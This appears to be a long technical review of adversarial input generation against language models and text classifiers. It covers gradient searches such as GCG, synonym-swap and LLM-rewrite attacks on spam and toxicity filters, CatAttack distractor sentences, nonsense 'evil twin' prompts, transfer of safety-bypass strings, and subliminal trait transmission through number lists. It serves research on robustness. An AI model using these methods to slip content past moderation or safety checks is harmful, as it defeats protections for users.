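Researchers took prompts from earlier searches, generated new swaps from GCG's shortlist, and recorded the ones that increased the activation. Tokens near the top of the shortlist were not much more likely to help than those near the bottom, but when they did help, they tended to help more. The gradient estimate is therefore noisy but occasionally leads to a very good swap.

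Some helpful tokens never came near the top of the gradient ranking. Cardoso and colleagues also sampled replacements from the model's own predictions, and many of the replacements that worked had poor gradient estimates. The worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

Results also varied by chance between runs. When the researchers ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt, the median gap between the best and worst final activations was 0.20, where 1 is the strongest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text. Starting from text the model had written gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases.

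Wallace and colleagues had found the opposite for their triggers, which reached similar losses from different random starts. The difference may come from how hard each goal is. Many strings can make a film review seem negative, but a feature may respond to only one token in the vocabulary.

### Faster searches and more readable strings

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to deal with these problems. It builds its starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It also divides the prompts into groups that don't compete at first, so that one early success doesn't displace the other candidates. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of 486 features, with about 80 seconds per search for each method.

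The comparison also included BEAST, which builds a prompt from likely tokens without gradients. GCG beat it on only 56.4% of the features, and BEAST did slightly better in the last layers. For this goal, at least, the gradient gave a modest advantage over testing more candidates.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for the gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a small predictor that estimates the gradient from activations in the forward pass. The prediction can be inexact because the program still chooses the final swap by its true loss. The amount of computation saved depends on how many candidates the program tests per step. With 512 forward passes for every backward pass, as in the earlier example, removing the backward pass would save less than 1%. It would save much more in a search that tests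 only a few candidates per step.

*GPT, But Backwards* (2025) presents SODA, a white-box method for recovering the exact input that produced a given output, and reports a fourfold improvement over the strongest earlier methods. That task is stricter than finding any string that produces a chosen output, so the improvement may not be the same when any such string will do.

To make strings more readable, a program can add a fluency penalty to the loss:

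total loss = target loss + λ × average surprise per token of the string

The average surprise is the logarithm of the string's perplexity, so odd sequences get a higher penalty. The weight λ sets how much fluency matters. Some researchers hoped the penalty would also keep the search from getting stuck among nonsense strings. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding the penalty to GCG with weights from 0.3 to 9, and found that higher weights made the search less successful.

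The penalty didn't make the strings easier to interpret either. Three people, including one of the researchers, rated how clearly each prompt showed what its feature responds to. GCG's ratings were about the same with and without a penalty of weight 1, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher. A prompt that activated its feature strongly was usually easy to interpret even if its grammar was poor. That may not hold for target completions, where a nonsense string can produce the chosen completion without containing a pattern that a reader would recognise.

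### Where the search fails

GCG needs white-box access, so outsiders can't run it directly on a closed model. They can search on an open model and hope that the string also works on the closed one, or use methods that need only a model's outputs.

The search also takes a lot of computation, and the program has to repeat it for each new target. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used HotFlip-style swaps to make search engines rank irrelevant passages first. They tested 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or as many as 131,072 candidates per passage. Smaller searches made some models look more robust than they were. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no string can produce the target. The problem is worse with larger models, because each test takes longer.

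A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck in a local minimum, where no single swap lowers the loss but a combination of swaps would. Suppose the current loss is 3.0. Changing only the first token raises it to 3.6 and changing only the second raises it to 3.4, but changing both lowers it to 1.0. GCG can sometimes escape because it keeps the best string in each new batch even if that string is worse than the current one. But it has no way to identify which increases will lead to a lower loss later, so people often run several searches from different starting points.

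Finally, a string may stop working when someone types it, because GCG can choose a non-canonical sequence of tokens, which is one the tokenizer would not produce from the same text. If the search chose "th" followed by "e" in the toy vocabulary, the tokenizer would convert the typed text to the single token "the", which may have no effect.

Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by decoding the trigger to text after each swap and tokenizing it again. They found that the problem rarely affected their search, but their triggers had only about three to six tokens. A longer string has more places where neighbouring tokens can merge. If each boundary had a 5% chance of changing, a six-token string would keep its tokens about 77% of the time and a 20-token string about 38%. A program can avoid the problem by rejecting any candidate whose tokens change when it is decoded and tokenized again, but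 this also rules out some of the strings with the lowest loss.

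## How are misleading inputs generated without access to the model's weights?

Someone who can't compute gradients can still change a text, send it to the model and see whether the answer changes. FormatSpread did this with prompt layouts. Other programs search for an edit that makes a model give a wrong answer. Early ones swapped single words, while newer ones use language models to rewrite the text.

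Some black-box services return the probability of each possible answer, while others return only the answer. With the probabilities, a program can tell that an edit has weakened the model's confidence even when the answer stays the same.

### Swapping words for synonyms

TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues published in 2019, needs the probabilities. It first deletes each word in turn to find out which ones the classifier depends on. If the classifier gives the text x the label y, the importance of a word w is

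importance(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w)

Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative gives "A dull plot and wooden acting" a 0.95 probability of being negative. The program generating the misleading input skips function words such as "a" and "and".

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| wooden | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| plot | 0.93 | 0.02 |
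| acting | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The program starts with "dull" and looks up the nearest words in a set of embeddings that researchers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It rejects words with a different part of speech, such as "dully". It also runs the old and new sentences through a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one list of numbers, and rejects the replacement if the two lists differ too much. The classifier then scores the remaining candidates. Say "tedious" gives 0.94, "bland" 0.78 and "blunt" 0.66.

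None of these changes the label, so the program keeps "blunt", which lowered the probability most, and moves on to "wooden". Replacing it with "rigid" gives 0.47, and "stiff" gives 0.44. Either one makes "positive" the more likely label, so the program picks whichever keeps the sentence closer to the original, as measured by the encoder. If that is "stiff", the result is "A blunt plot and stiff acting". The search took ten queries: one for the original, four for the deletions and five for the replacements.

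Most people would still call this review negative, so the classifier is wrong. But "blunt" means "dull" only when the subject is a knife, and nobody would call a plot blunt.

Longer texts take many more queries. On IMDb film reviews, which averaged more than 200 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from about 91% to 14% and used over 1,000 queries per review.

### Replacements that fit the sentence

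A list of synonyms offers the same replacements for a word whatever the rest of the sentence says. In 2020 two groups replaced the list with a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to fill in missing words. Given "A ___ plot and wooden acting", it might suggest "thin", "weak" or "clever". All three are grammatical and sound less odd than "blunt". One of the methods, BERT-Attack, used fewer than half as many queries as TextFooler on the IMDb reviews.

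A masked model predicts words that could plausibly fill a gap, including words with opposite meanings, so "clever" fits as well as "thin" does. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible when it generates suggestions, which keeps them closer to that word, but the program still has to check their meaning separately.

In 2018, Mohit Iyyer and colleagues changed sentence structure instead. To get many pairs of sentences with the same content but different structures, they translated the Czech half of a large Czech–English collection back into English. A parser then labelled the grammatical structure of each sentence. They used these pairs to train a network to paraphrase a sentence in a given target structure.

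Users can give a rough outline instead of the whole sentence structure, such as a subordinate clause followed by a main clause, and a second network fills in the details. "The film is slow, but the ending works" might become "Although the film is slow, the ending works." To look for errors, a program generates one paraphrase for each of several outlines and sends them all to the classifier. It needs only the classifier's labels, and very few queries because it doesn't use one answer to choose the next paraphrase. But if an outline doesn't suit the sentence, the paraphrase can lose part of the content.

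### Do the altered texts mean the same?

All of these methods count an attempt as successful when the label changes and the meaning stays the same. The label is easy to check, but to judge meaning, most of the programs rely on similarity scores, which can be badly wrong.

In 2020 John Morris and colleagues examined the output of TextFooler and another synonym-swapping method. The swaps often changed the meaning of the text, and 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. The researchers used people's judgments of the texts to set stricter limits. A replacement word needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, and the altered sentence a similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means identical. They also added a grammar checker. With these changes, the methods' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

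Jin and colleagues had also asked people to check TextFooler's output, and these readers gave the altered film reviews the original label about nine times out of ten. The two results are compatible because the readers answered different questions. "A blunt plot and stiff acting" is still a negative review, although it no longer says quite what the critic wrote. If the classifier only has to detect opinions, keeping the label may be enough. A claim that small edits with the same meaning fool the model requires a stricter test of whether the meaning stayed the same, and word swaps rarely pass it. HotFlip's whole-word swaps had the same problem.

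Part of the problem is that sentence encoders measure meaning poorly. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, compared a sentence about a project that was "a complete success" with one about a project that was "a complete failure". The encoder that TextFooler uses gave the pair a similarity of 0.82, while GPT-4o, when asked to compare them, gave them 1 out of 10. The same encoder gave only 0.29 to a spam message and a rewritten version that served the same purpose. Any threshold between 0.29 and 0.82 would therefore accept the sentence with the opposite meaning and reject the rewritten spam.

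### Language models that do the rewriting

Sultana and colleagues therefore used language models both to rewrite texts and to check them. Their main method, Dynamic Deceptor, needs only the classifier's labels. It uses one model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, in five roles, each with its own instructions.

The first model is the target, which classifies the text. The second explains the label, for example by pointing out that "limited time" is typical of spam. This explanation is a guess, because no part of the process examines the target's internals. The third turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text, and the fourth carries them out. The fifth rates how similar the new text is to the original on a scale from 1 to 10. If the label hasn't changed or the rating is too low, the program sends this result back to the second and third models and tries again, for up to eight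 rounds.

The researchers tried this on spam, hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and false political claims. They used 100 texts from most collections and 300 from the second spam collection, leaving out any that the target already misclassified. The table gives the percentage of texts for which Dynamic Deceptor changed the target's label and passed its own similarity check. For the last column, the researchers gave the altered texts that GPT-4o misclassified to a separate classifier.

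| Task | GPT-4o rewrites, GPT-4o classifies | Llama rewrites, Llama classifies | GPT-4o rewrites, Llama classifies | GPT-4o's successes that fool a separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5 | 63.5 | 53.1 | 86.3 |
| Other spam | 47.4 | 61.3 | 47.8 | 99.3 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 86.0 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| False claims | 65.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 72.0 |

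Sultana and colleagues tested an older method that asks a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, without first asking why the target chose its label. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts, even though they had switched off its quality filters to give it the best chance. They conclude that modern models resist small, unguided changes but not guided ones.

The printed examples suggest another explanation. In one, an offensive tweet rates a woman on a scale of 1 to 10 and uses an insult for her. The third model wrote instructions asking for a "respectful and non-objectifying" version, and the new tweet calls her "this person". In another, the rewriting removed all the swearing from a comment full of it. GPT-4o no longer labelled these texts as offensive or toxic, and many people would agree. If the rewriting removes what made a text offensive, the new label may be correct.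 That would also explain why all the rewritten tweets got past the separate classifier.

The false claims have a similar problem. One was that a member of Congress was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a company that later failed. The rewritten version, that he supported the guarantee, is a different claim and could be true even though the original was false.

Sultana and colleagues acknowledge these "neutralizing effects". They also report that the rewriting model sometimes made up scenarios in the false claims and often replaced the links and phone numbers in spam with placeholders. As they point out, a real spammer could put the details back, but spam filters look for links, among other things, so the restored message might be caught.

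The similarity check should have caught many of these changes. Llama was especially poor at judging similarity. In a simpler version of the method, without the second and third roles, it gave high similarity ratings to many rewritten spam messages that were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Raising the required similarity rating from 5 to 7 cut Llama's success rate on text-message spam from 62.9% to 40.6%, but barely changed several of the other rates.

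The paper also reports better evidence of a real error. An existing toxicity classifier gave a score of 0.966, close to the maximum, to a sentence that told people not to use a certain insult. That score is clearly wrong, and it seems to depend on one word.

### CatAttack

A program can avoid changing a text's meaning by adding something irrelevant to the text instead of rewriting it. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tried this on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. They searched, without using gradients, for sentences that would cause mistakes when attached to any maths problem, much as the universal triggers of 2019 did for any film review. They named the method CatAttack after one of the sentences it found: "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."

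The search works on one problem at a time. GPT-4o receives a problem with its correct answer and adds a few words before or after the problem. It then criticises its own version and revises it if the added words have changed the problem. Another model tries to solve the new version, and a judge model compares its answer with the correct one. If the answer is right, the attempt has failed, and GPT-4o reads the record of failed attempts and tries again, up to 20 times.

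The researchers wanted to mislead DeepSeek R1, but each attempt on R1 would have meant waiting for a long chain of reasoning. They instead searched for misleading inputs using DeepSeek V3, a faster model from the same company, and hoped that those inputs would also work on R1.

V3 solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems in their original form. For 574 of these (35%), the search found an altered version that V3 got wrong. R1 got 114 of those 574 altered versions wrong, about 20%.

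People then checked the altered problems that R1 had failed. Only 60% still had the same meaning as the original, even though GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the meaning and had checked its own output. In about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the human checkers' answer. So about 55 of the 114 apparent successes (0.6 × 0.8 × 114) were real errors on problems whose meaning had not changed. That is 3.4% of the 1,618 problems the search started with.

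From the successful versions, the researchers picked three sentences that didn't depend on the problem. They were the cat fact, advice about money ("Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."), and a hint ("Could the answer possibly be around 175?").

### How much harm does the cat sentence do?

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three sentences on 225 new problems, using R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output. They ran each version of a problem six times. They report the error rate for each single sentence as a multiple of the normal rate, and the percentages in the table are approximate conversions of those multiples.

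| Added sentence | Wrong answers, R1 (%) | Wrong answers, smaller model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Advice about saving | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Cats | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Hint of 175 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| At least one of the three | 4.5 | 8.0 |

Rajeev and colleagues state in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The table doesn't support this. If its columns follow the paper's order for the sentences, the cat sentence had no effect on R1 and a small one on the other model. Even if the order is different, no single sentence more than doubled the error rate on either model.

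The abstract also reports an increase of more than 300%. This refers to the last row, where R1's error rate is three times the normal one, which is an increase of 200%. That row has a further problem. It counts a failure if any of the three sentences leads to a wrong answer, so each problem gets three chances to fail. If a model errs 1.5% of the time and the added sentences do nothing, the chance of at least one error in three independent attempts is

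1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and the measured figure is 8.0%. A model that fails a hard problem once will often fail it again, so real errors aren't independent, and the expected figures would be lower. The single-sentence results for the hint and the savings advice also suggest some effect. But with 225 problems, 1.5% is three or four problems and 4.5% is about ten, so the evidence for a threefold increase is weak.

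*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested a model that answered questions by choosing operations such as "last" and "min". Some questions were given extra phrases that added no content but contained words the model associated with the wrong operations. Four such phrases together lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. A second set of empty phrases, made from words the model mostly ignored, lowered it only to 27.1%, so the choice of words mattered, not just the presence of extra text. CatAttack's results have no such control, so a randomly chosen sentence might do as much harm as the cat fact.

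The hint of 175 also differs from the other two additions because a student who read it at the end of an exam question would reasonably take it as information from the examiner. R1 sometimes treated it that way. In a geometry problem with the answer 61, R1 reached a contradiction, wrote that the problem suggested a number around 175, and answered 175. That is a bad way to do maths, but the hint was not an irrelevant distraction.

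In another of the paper's examples, the supposed error is the correct answer. The model has to find Bob's weight, given that he and Jim weigh 200 pounds together and that Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. Its answer changes from 171.43 to 160 when the hint is added. The second answer is correct, since Jim would then weigh 40 pounds, and 160 − 3 × 40 = 40, which is a quarter of 160. The dataset's reference answer may be wrong, in which case the judge would have marked a right answer as a failure.

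### Longer answers and other models

The added sentences also made many responses longer, which costs money even when the final answer is right. R1 used 2,346 tokens on the geometry problem without the hint and 16,420 with it. The next table shows how often a response exceeded a given multiple of its original length.

| Model | Over 1.5 times (%) | Over 2 times (%) | Over 4 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
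| OpenAI o1 | 26.4 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0 | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| Smaller model trained on R1's output | 42.2 | 32.5 | 15.3 |

These figures have no baseline. Reasoning models can write responses of very different lengths to the same problem, so some responses would have doubled in length without any added sentence. The differences between the models may be more informative. The smaller DeepSeek model's responses doubled in length about five times as often as o3-mini's, although its response lengths could also just vary more.

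A revised version of the paper came out in July 2025. According to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a news item from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, the researchers added the sentences to 1,000 problems from GSM8K, and some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* names DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 among the models tested. An increase of 700% could mean a rise from 0.5% to 4%, so without the underlying error rates, readers can't tell whether the models became unreliable or only a little less accurate. All of the named models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

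### Access, queries and readability

The methods make different demands on the person using them.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Queries for each text | How the result reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Probabilities | Ten in the short example, over 1,000 for long reviews | Often awkward |
| Masked-model swaps | Probabilities | Fewer than TextFooler | More natural, but a word may change the meaning |
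| Controlled paraphrase | Labels | One per outline | Natural if the outline suits the sentence |
| Dynamic Deceptor | Labels | About ten at most | Natural, but often milder or with a different claim |
| CatAttack | Answers from a similar model | Up to 20 during the search, none afterwards | Clear but out of place |

Even TextFooler's thousand queries are far fewer than the 256,000 forward passes in the example of a GCG search, though GCG's task of producing an exact output is harder. Sultana and colleagues point out that the early word-swapping methods depend on probabilities that modern language models don't expose. That dependence limits TextFooler more than its query count does.

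The number of queries to the target also leaves out calls to the other models. Dynamic Deceptor sends the target only a few texts, but it calls the explaining, instructing, rewriting and checking models again in each round. With GPT-4o, this cost about 7 cents per text. The simpler version cost 1.5 cents and did nearly as well on four of the five collections, but its success rate on text-message spam was 25.3%, compared with 51.5% for Dynamic Deceptor.

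CatAttack, by contrast, does its search in advance. The search needs problems with known answers and many calls to several models, but anyone can then attach the finished sentence to a new problem without searching again. However, the sentence is easy to spot, because a person who reads a probability question followed by a fact about cats knows at once which part to ignore.

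## Why does text that is meaningless to people steer a model?

The out-of-place sentence about cats is readable, but the strings that gradient-guided searches find usually look like nonsense. Some of them still make a model answer a particular question correctly. One explanation is that these strings contain features that the model also uses to read ordinary text. A competing explanation is that training never determined how the model should respond to such strings. Both explanations concern what happens inside the network, which researchers have studied most directly with simpler kinds of damaged text.

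### Following a changed token through the network

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) damaged 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and gave them to four versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. All six models are small and old, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 at a damage rate of 30%. Lower surprise per token means better predictions. Output divergence compares what the model writes after the damaged passage with what it writes after the clean one, on a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1 (nothing in common).

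| Damage | Surprise per token | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0 |
| Random characters | 7.2 | 0.88 |
| Neighbouring keys | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 8.6 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 7.4 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 5.4 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 6.0 | 0.39 |

Random characters changed the model's output most, even though random tokens were the hardest for it to predict. But the error rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts characters and the other counts tokens. If each character has a 30% chance of changing, then 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% of five-letter words contain at least one error, whereas replacing 30% of the tokens leaves the other 70% intact. Changing a character can also make the tokenizer split a word into rare fragments, as *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Shuffling did the least harm to the output, but it only reordered one stretch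 of each passage.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When the rate of random characters rose from 30% to 50%, surprise fell from 7.2 to 6.7 while output divergence rose to 0.93. Surprise probably fell because another random character is easier to predict in a text made mostly of them.

To find out which parts of the network pass the damage on, Chan and colleagues used activation patching. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes its own weighted average over earlier positions. The researchers ran the model on the clean text and saved the output of one head. They then ran it on the damaged text, replaced that head's output with the saved one and let the rest of the network continue. The recovery shows how much of the damage this undid:

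recovery = (patched − damaged) / (clean − damaged) × 100%

Suppose surprise is 4 for the clean text, 8 for the damaged text and 7 after patching. The recovery is then (7 − 8) / (4 − 8) = 25%. Patching makes sense only if the positions in the two texts line up, so Chan and colleagues used it only for token substitution and shuffling, which keep the number of tokens the same. For the same reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which patches groups of positions instead of single heads, excludes examples whose length changes.

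Chan and colleagues also gave each head a copying score, which measures how often the head promotes the token it attends to. They passed a token's embedding through the head's weights and converted the result directly into output scores, skipping the rest of the network. The copying score is the share of 5,000 sampled tokens for which the same token was among the top five outputs.

Among GPT-2's 144 heads, those with higher copying scores tended to undo more of the damage when patched. The rank correlation between copying score and recovery in surprise was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling, compared with between −0.15 and 0.25 for the three other types of head the researchers measured. This may be because a head that copies passes on a wrong token as readily as a right one. Such heads could also just have more influence on the output in general, but the correlations were still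 0.73 and 0.51 after the researchers adjusted for each head's layer and the size of its weights. Even so, they caution that this doesn't show copying to be the cause.

### Chosen swaps and random ones

The same researchers compared random token swaps with swaps chosen by a HotFlip-style search. The search picked random positions, used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements for each, and kept the one that raised surprise most. For the control, they put random tokens in the same positions.

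At 30%, the smallest GPT-2's surprise was 11.0 with the chosen tokens and 8.5 with the random ones. A model that gave every vocabulary entry an equal chance would score 10.8, slightly better than GPT-2 did with the chosen tokens. The chosen tokens did more harm than the random ones in all six models, at both 5% and 30%.

Because the positions were the same, the difference must come from the choice of replacement. Part of the difference is to be expected, since the search picked tokens for their effect on surprise, which the researchers then measured. Output divergence, which the search didn't target, rose less, from 0.57 to 0.64. GPT-2's activations also moved further from those for the clean text.

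Testing candidates may contribute more to the effect than the gradient does. When the search considered only the top-ranked token at each position, surprise was 8.9, not far above the result for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it reached 11.7. The one-candidate version may have made fewer swaps, because the program rejects any swap that doesn't raise surprise. A control that tried 50 random tokens at each position and kept the one that raised surprise most would show how much the gradient contributes.

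### Evil twins

Disrupting a model is easier than getting it to do something specific. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for nonsense strings that work like ordinary prompts, which they call evil twins. They started with prompts such as "Describe the star formation process." and had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each. Then they used GCG to search for a different prompt that made the same answers likely. For the star formation prompt, the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect".

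They measured the distance between the two prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers to the original prompt, of

log P(answer | original) − log P(answer | twin)

The distance is zero if each answer is as likely after one prompt as after the other. For the star formation twin it was 4.4, so a typical answer was e⁴·⁴ ≈ 80 times less likely after the twin than after the original. The researchers also showed the answers to GPT-4 and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. Its suggestion, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", was a much worse match than the twin, with a distance of 16.3, or a factor of about 12 million.

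Across 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion found a twin closer to the original than that suggestion 92% of the time, but searches that started from arbitrary tokens did so only 54% of the time.

A low distance means that the model gives similar probabilities to the exact wording of the answers, which is stricter than preserving the topic. For "Name two ways to aerate soil.", GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which adds a garden and leaves out the number. The twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". At least some of this apparent nonsense therefore has a meaning that the model could have learned from ordinary text.

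### Hidden meaning or gaps in training?

Gaps in training are one possible explanation. Training text contains only a tiny fraction of all possible strings, but the model has to produce an output for the others too, even though it was never trained on them. With so many strings to choose from, a search may find one that produces the target output by accident.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about why such text steers a model. The researchers used GCG to find ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training data, write a chosen continuation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in these prompts never occur in the training data. The paper also cites earlier work by Kervadec and colleagues, who found that machine-generated prompts often take different pathways through a model's layers than comparable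 natural text does.

To test whether the strange tokens in a twin are just padding, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens in twins and in ordinary prompts with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the model's output more for twins, so the strange tokens matter even when no reader can tell why.

Rakotonirina and colleagues reached a different conclusion by testing many more replacements. They took 208 successful prompts for Pythia-6.9B and deleted tokens for as long as the model still wrote the same continuation. Then they tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each one that remained. The tokens turned out to have different roles:

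- About 20% of the tokens could go without changing the continuation at all. The researchers think these are left over because the search had to fill ten places.
- The last token was almost impossible to delete or replace. Together with the first token of the continuation, it usually formed a pair about as common as those in natural text.
- Some of the remaining tokens were keywords, which had few substitutes, usually with related meanings. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", for example.
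- Others were fillers. They couldn't be left out, but many unrelated tokens worked equally well in their place.

Fillers may explain the disagreement with Melamed and colleagues. A prompt could still work with any of hundreds of ordinary tokens in a given position, but not with the unknown-token marker there.

Some replacements also changed the answer in a sensible way. One prompt made the model write about "the largest city in Arizona", and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in the prompt changed "Arizona" to "Canada" in the output. Replacements changed a single word of the continuation in only about 3% of cases, but those cases are hard to explain if the whole string works by accident.

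The researchers could also delete an average of 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing the continuation, and again the last token mattered most. This suggests that nonsense prompts work partly because models already ignore much of their input. But shuffling the tokens almost completely changed the continuation for both kinds of prompt, so neither is just a list of keywords.

### Does the same string work on other models?

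One way to test the two explanations is to check whether a string transfers to models that played no part in the search. It should work on them if it relies on features many models learn, but fail if it relies on an accident in one model.

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B to other models and had GPT-4 rate the responses. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of them, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku. These models come from four different developers, so the twins' effect doesn't depend only on quirks of Vicuna. But any good model might infer the request from readable words such as "aerate soil", and the test had no control to measure the effect of those words alone.

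*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did include such a control. The researchers searched for nonsense that Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could translate back into an original passage. Each search started with the passage's words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks. The researchers then asked models ordinary questions about the passages. One set of passages described invented things, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and the other contained 100 easy maths problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

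| Passages | Models | Original | Shuffled words | Nonsense found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The two used in the search | 93 | 48 | 90 |
| Invented facts | Five others | 98 | 54 | 80 |
| Easy maths | The two used in the search | 74 | 16 | 31 |
| Easy maths | Five others | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The other five models, including GPT-4o, did much better with the strings found by the searches than with shuffled words. This is the best evidence that such strings contain features that models share, since strings that exploited only quirks of Mistral and Vicuna should have worked no better on the other models than shuffled words.

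However, part of the gain may come from restoring the word order. The sentence "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." became a jumble of code fragments and pieces of German, but "The", "stock" and "price" still appear in that order. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings keep some of the original words, and the results were much worse when they excluded those words from the search. They found that the original words usually had more influence on the model's internal state than the tokens around them, so the models were largely recognizing familiar words among meaningless tokens.

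A training experiment by Duan and colleagues suggests that the nonsense has some regularities. Models fine-tuned on nonsense versions of maths problems solved 31.8% of new problems in the same nonsense form, while models fine-tuned on the ordinary versions solved 20.6%. The researchers also replaced 1,000 general instructions with nonsense, kept the original answers, and trained models on the result. These models won 47% to 52% of comparisons against models trained on the readable instructions.

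A model learns a lot from the answers alone, so that second result is less striking than it seems. On a broad set of benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training with either readable or nonsense instructions and 58.2% after training with empty ones. The gap was much larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 76.0% with readable instructions, 74.8% with nonsense ones and 63.1% with empty ones.

Zou and colleagues reported that strings meant to get around safety training worked on several models, but *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that such strings transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. A model can understand a request and still refuse it, so a string's failure to get around safety training is weaker evidence about whether models share features than a model's failure to answer a question about stars.

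Transfer can also depend on direction. Melamed and colleagues found that in the Pythia family, twins made on large models worked very well on smaller ones, but twins made on small models did worse on larger ones. All Pythia models read the same text in the same order, so they may share accidental features as well as useful ones, and we can't tell from transfer within the family which kind explains it.

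The results fit the idea that a typical string mixes words or fragments that many models can use with tokens that suit only the model used in the search. Removing the recognisable words and testing the remaining tokens on other models would show how much of the string's effect is accidental.

### Why a number might make a model favour owls

Text can steer a model even when it contains no recognisable clue. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists then named owls as its favourite animal more often. Cloud's team called this subliminal learning. According to the Stanford lecture slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a trait passed from GPT-4.1 nano to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. We would expect this if the link between numbers and owls is an accidental feature of one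 model.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed an explanation called token entanglement. To score a vocabulary entry, a model multiplies its final internal state h by that entry's output vector u and adds up the results:

score = h · u

Token vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries or more. A space with d dimensions can contain at most d vectors at right angles to one another, so some tokens' vectors have to point partly in the same direction.

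For example, suppose there are two dimensions and three tokens, with "owl" at (1, 0), "087" at (0.5, 0.9) and "412" at (0, 1). If a prompt about owls moves the state by (2, 0), the score of "owl" rises by 2, that of "087" by 1 and that of "412" by 0. When the model next writes a number, the odds of "087" against "412" are e¹ ≈ 2.7 times what they were before. Moving the state towards "087" also raises the score of "owl", although the two are unrelated in meaning.

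Zur and colleagues looked for numbers linked to animals by telling Qwen-2.5 7B to love an animal, asking for its favourite animal and finding the number with the highest probability. They then told the model to love that number instead and asked the same question. When the number was "087", the probability of "owl" rose from 1%, and "owl" became one of the five most likely answers. When the number was "23", the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

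This worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on number lists had worked for seven. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for dogs and lions. For most animals, the teacher that loved the animal also used the linked numbers unusually often in its lists. In a test with GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers stopped the teacher from writing tokens with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens seem to carry only part of the trait.

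### How well does the explanation hold up?

Some number will always rank first, even if the differences are noise, so choosing the number with the strongest effect can make its link to an animal look more special than it is. *was it owl a dream*, an informal LessWrong post, examines published results for ten animals and finds that the numbers' scores depended much more on the animal than on the number. Telling the model to love peacocks raised the scores of all the numbers by about 9, while for octopuses even the highest-ranked number's score fell slightly. The post is based on one night's work, and its author considers it inconclusive.

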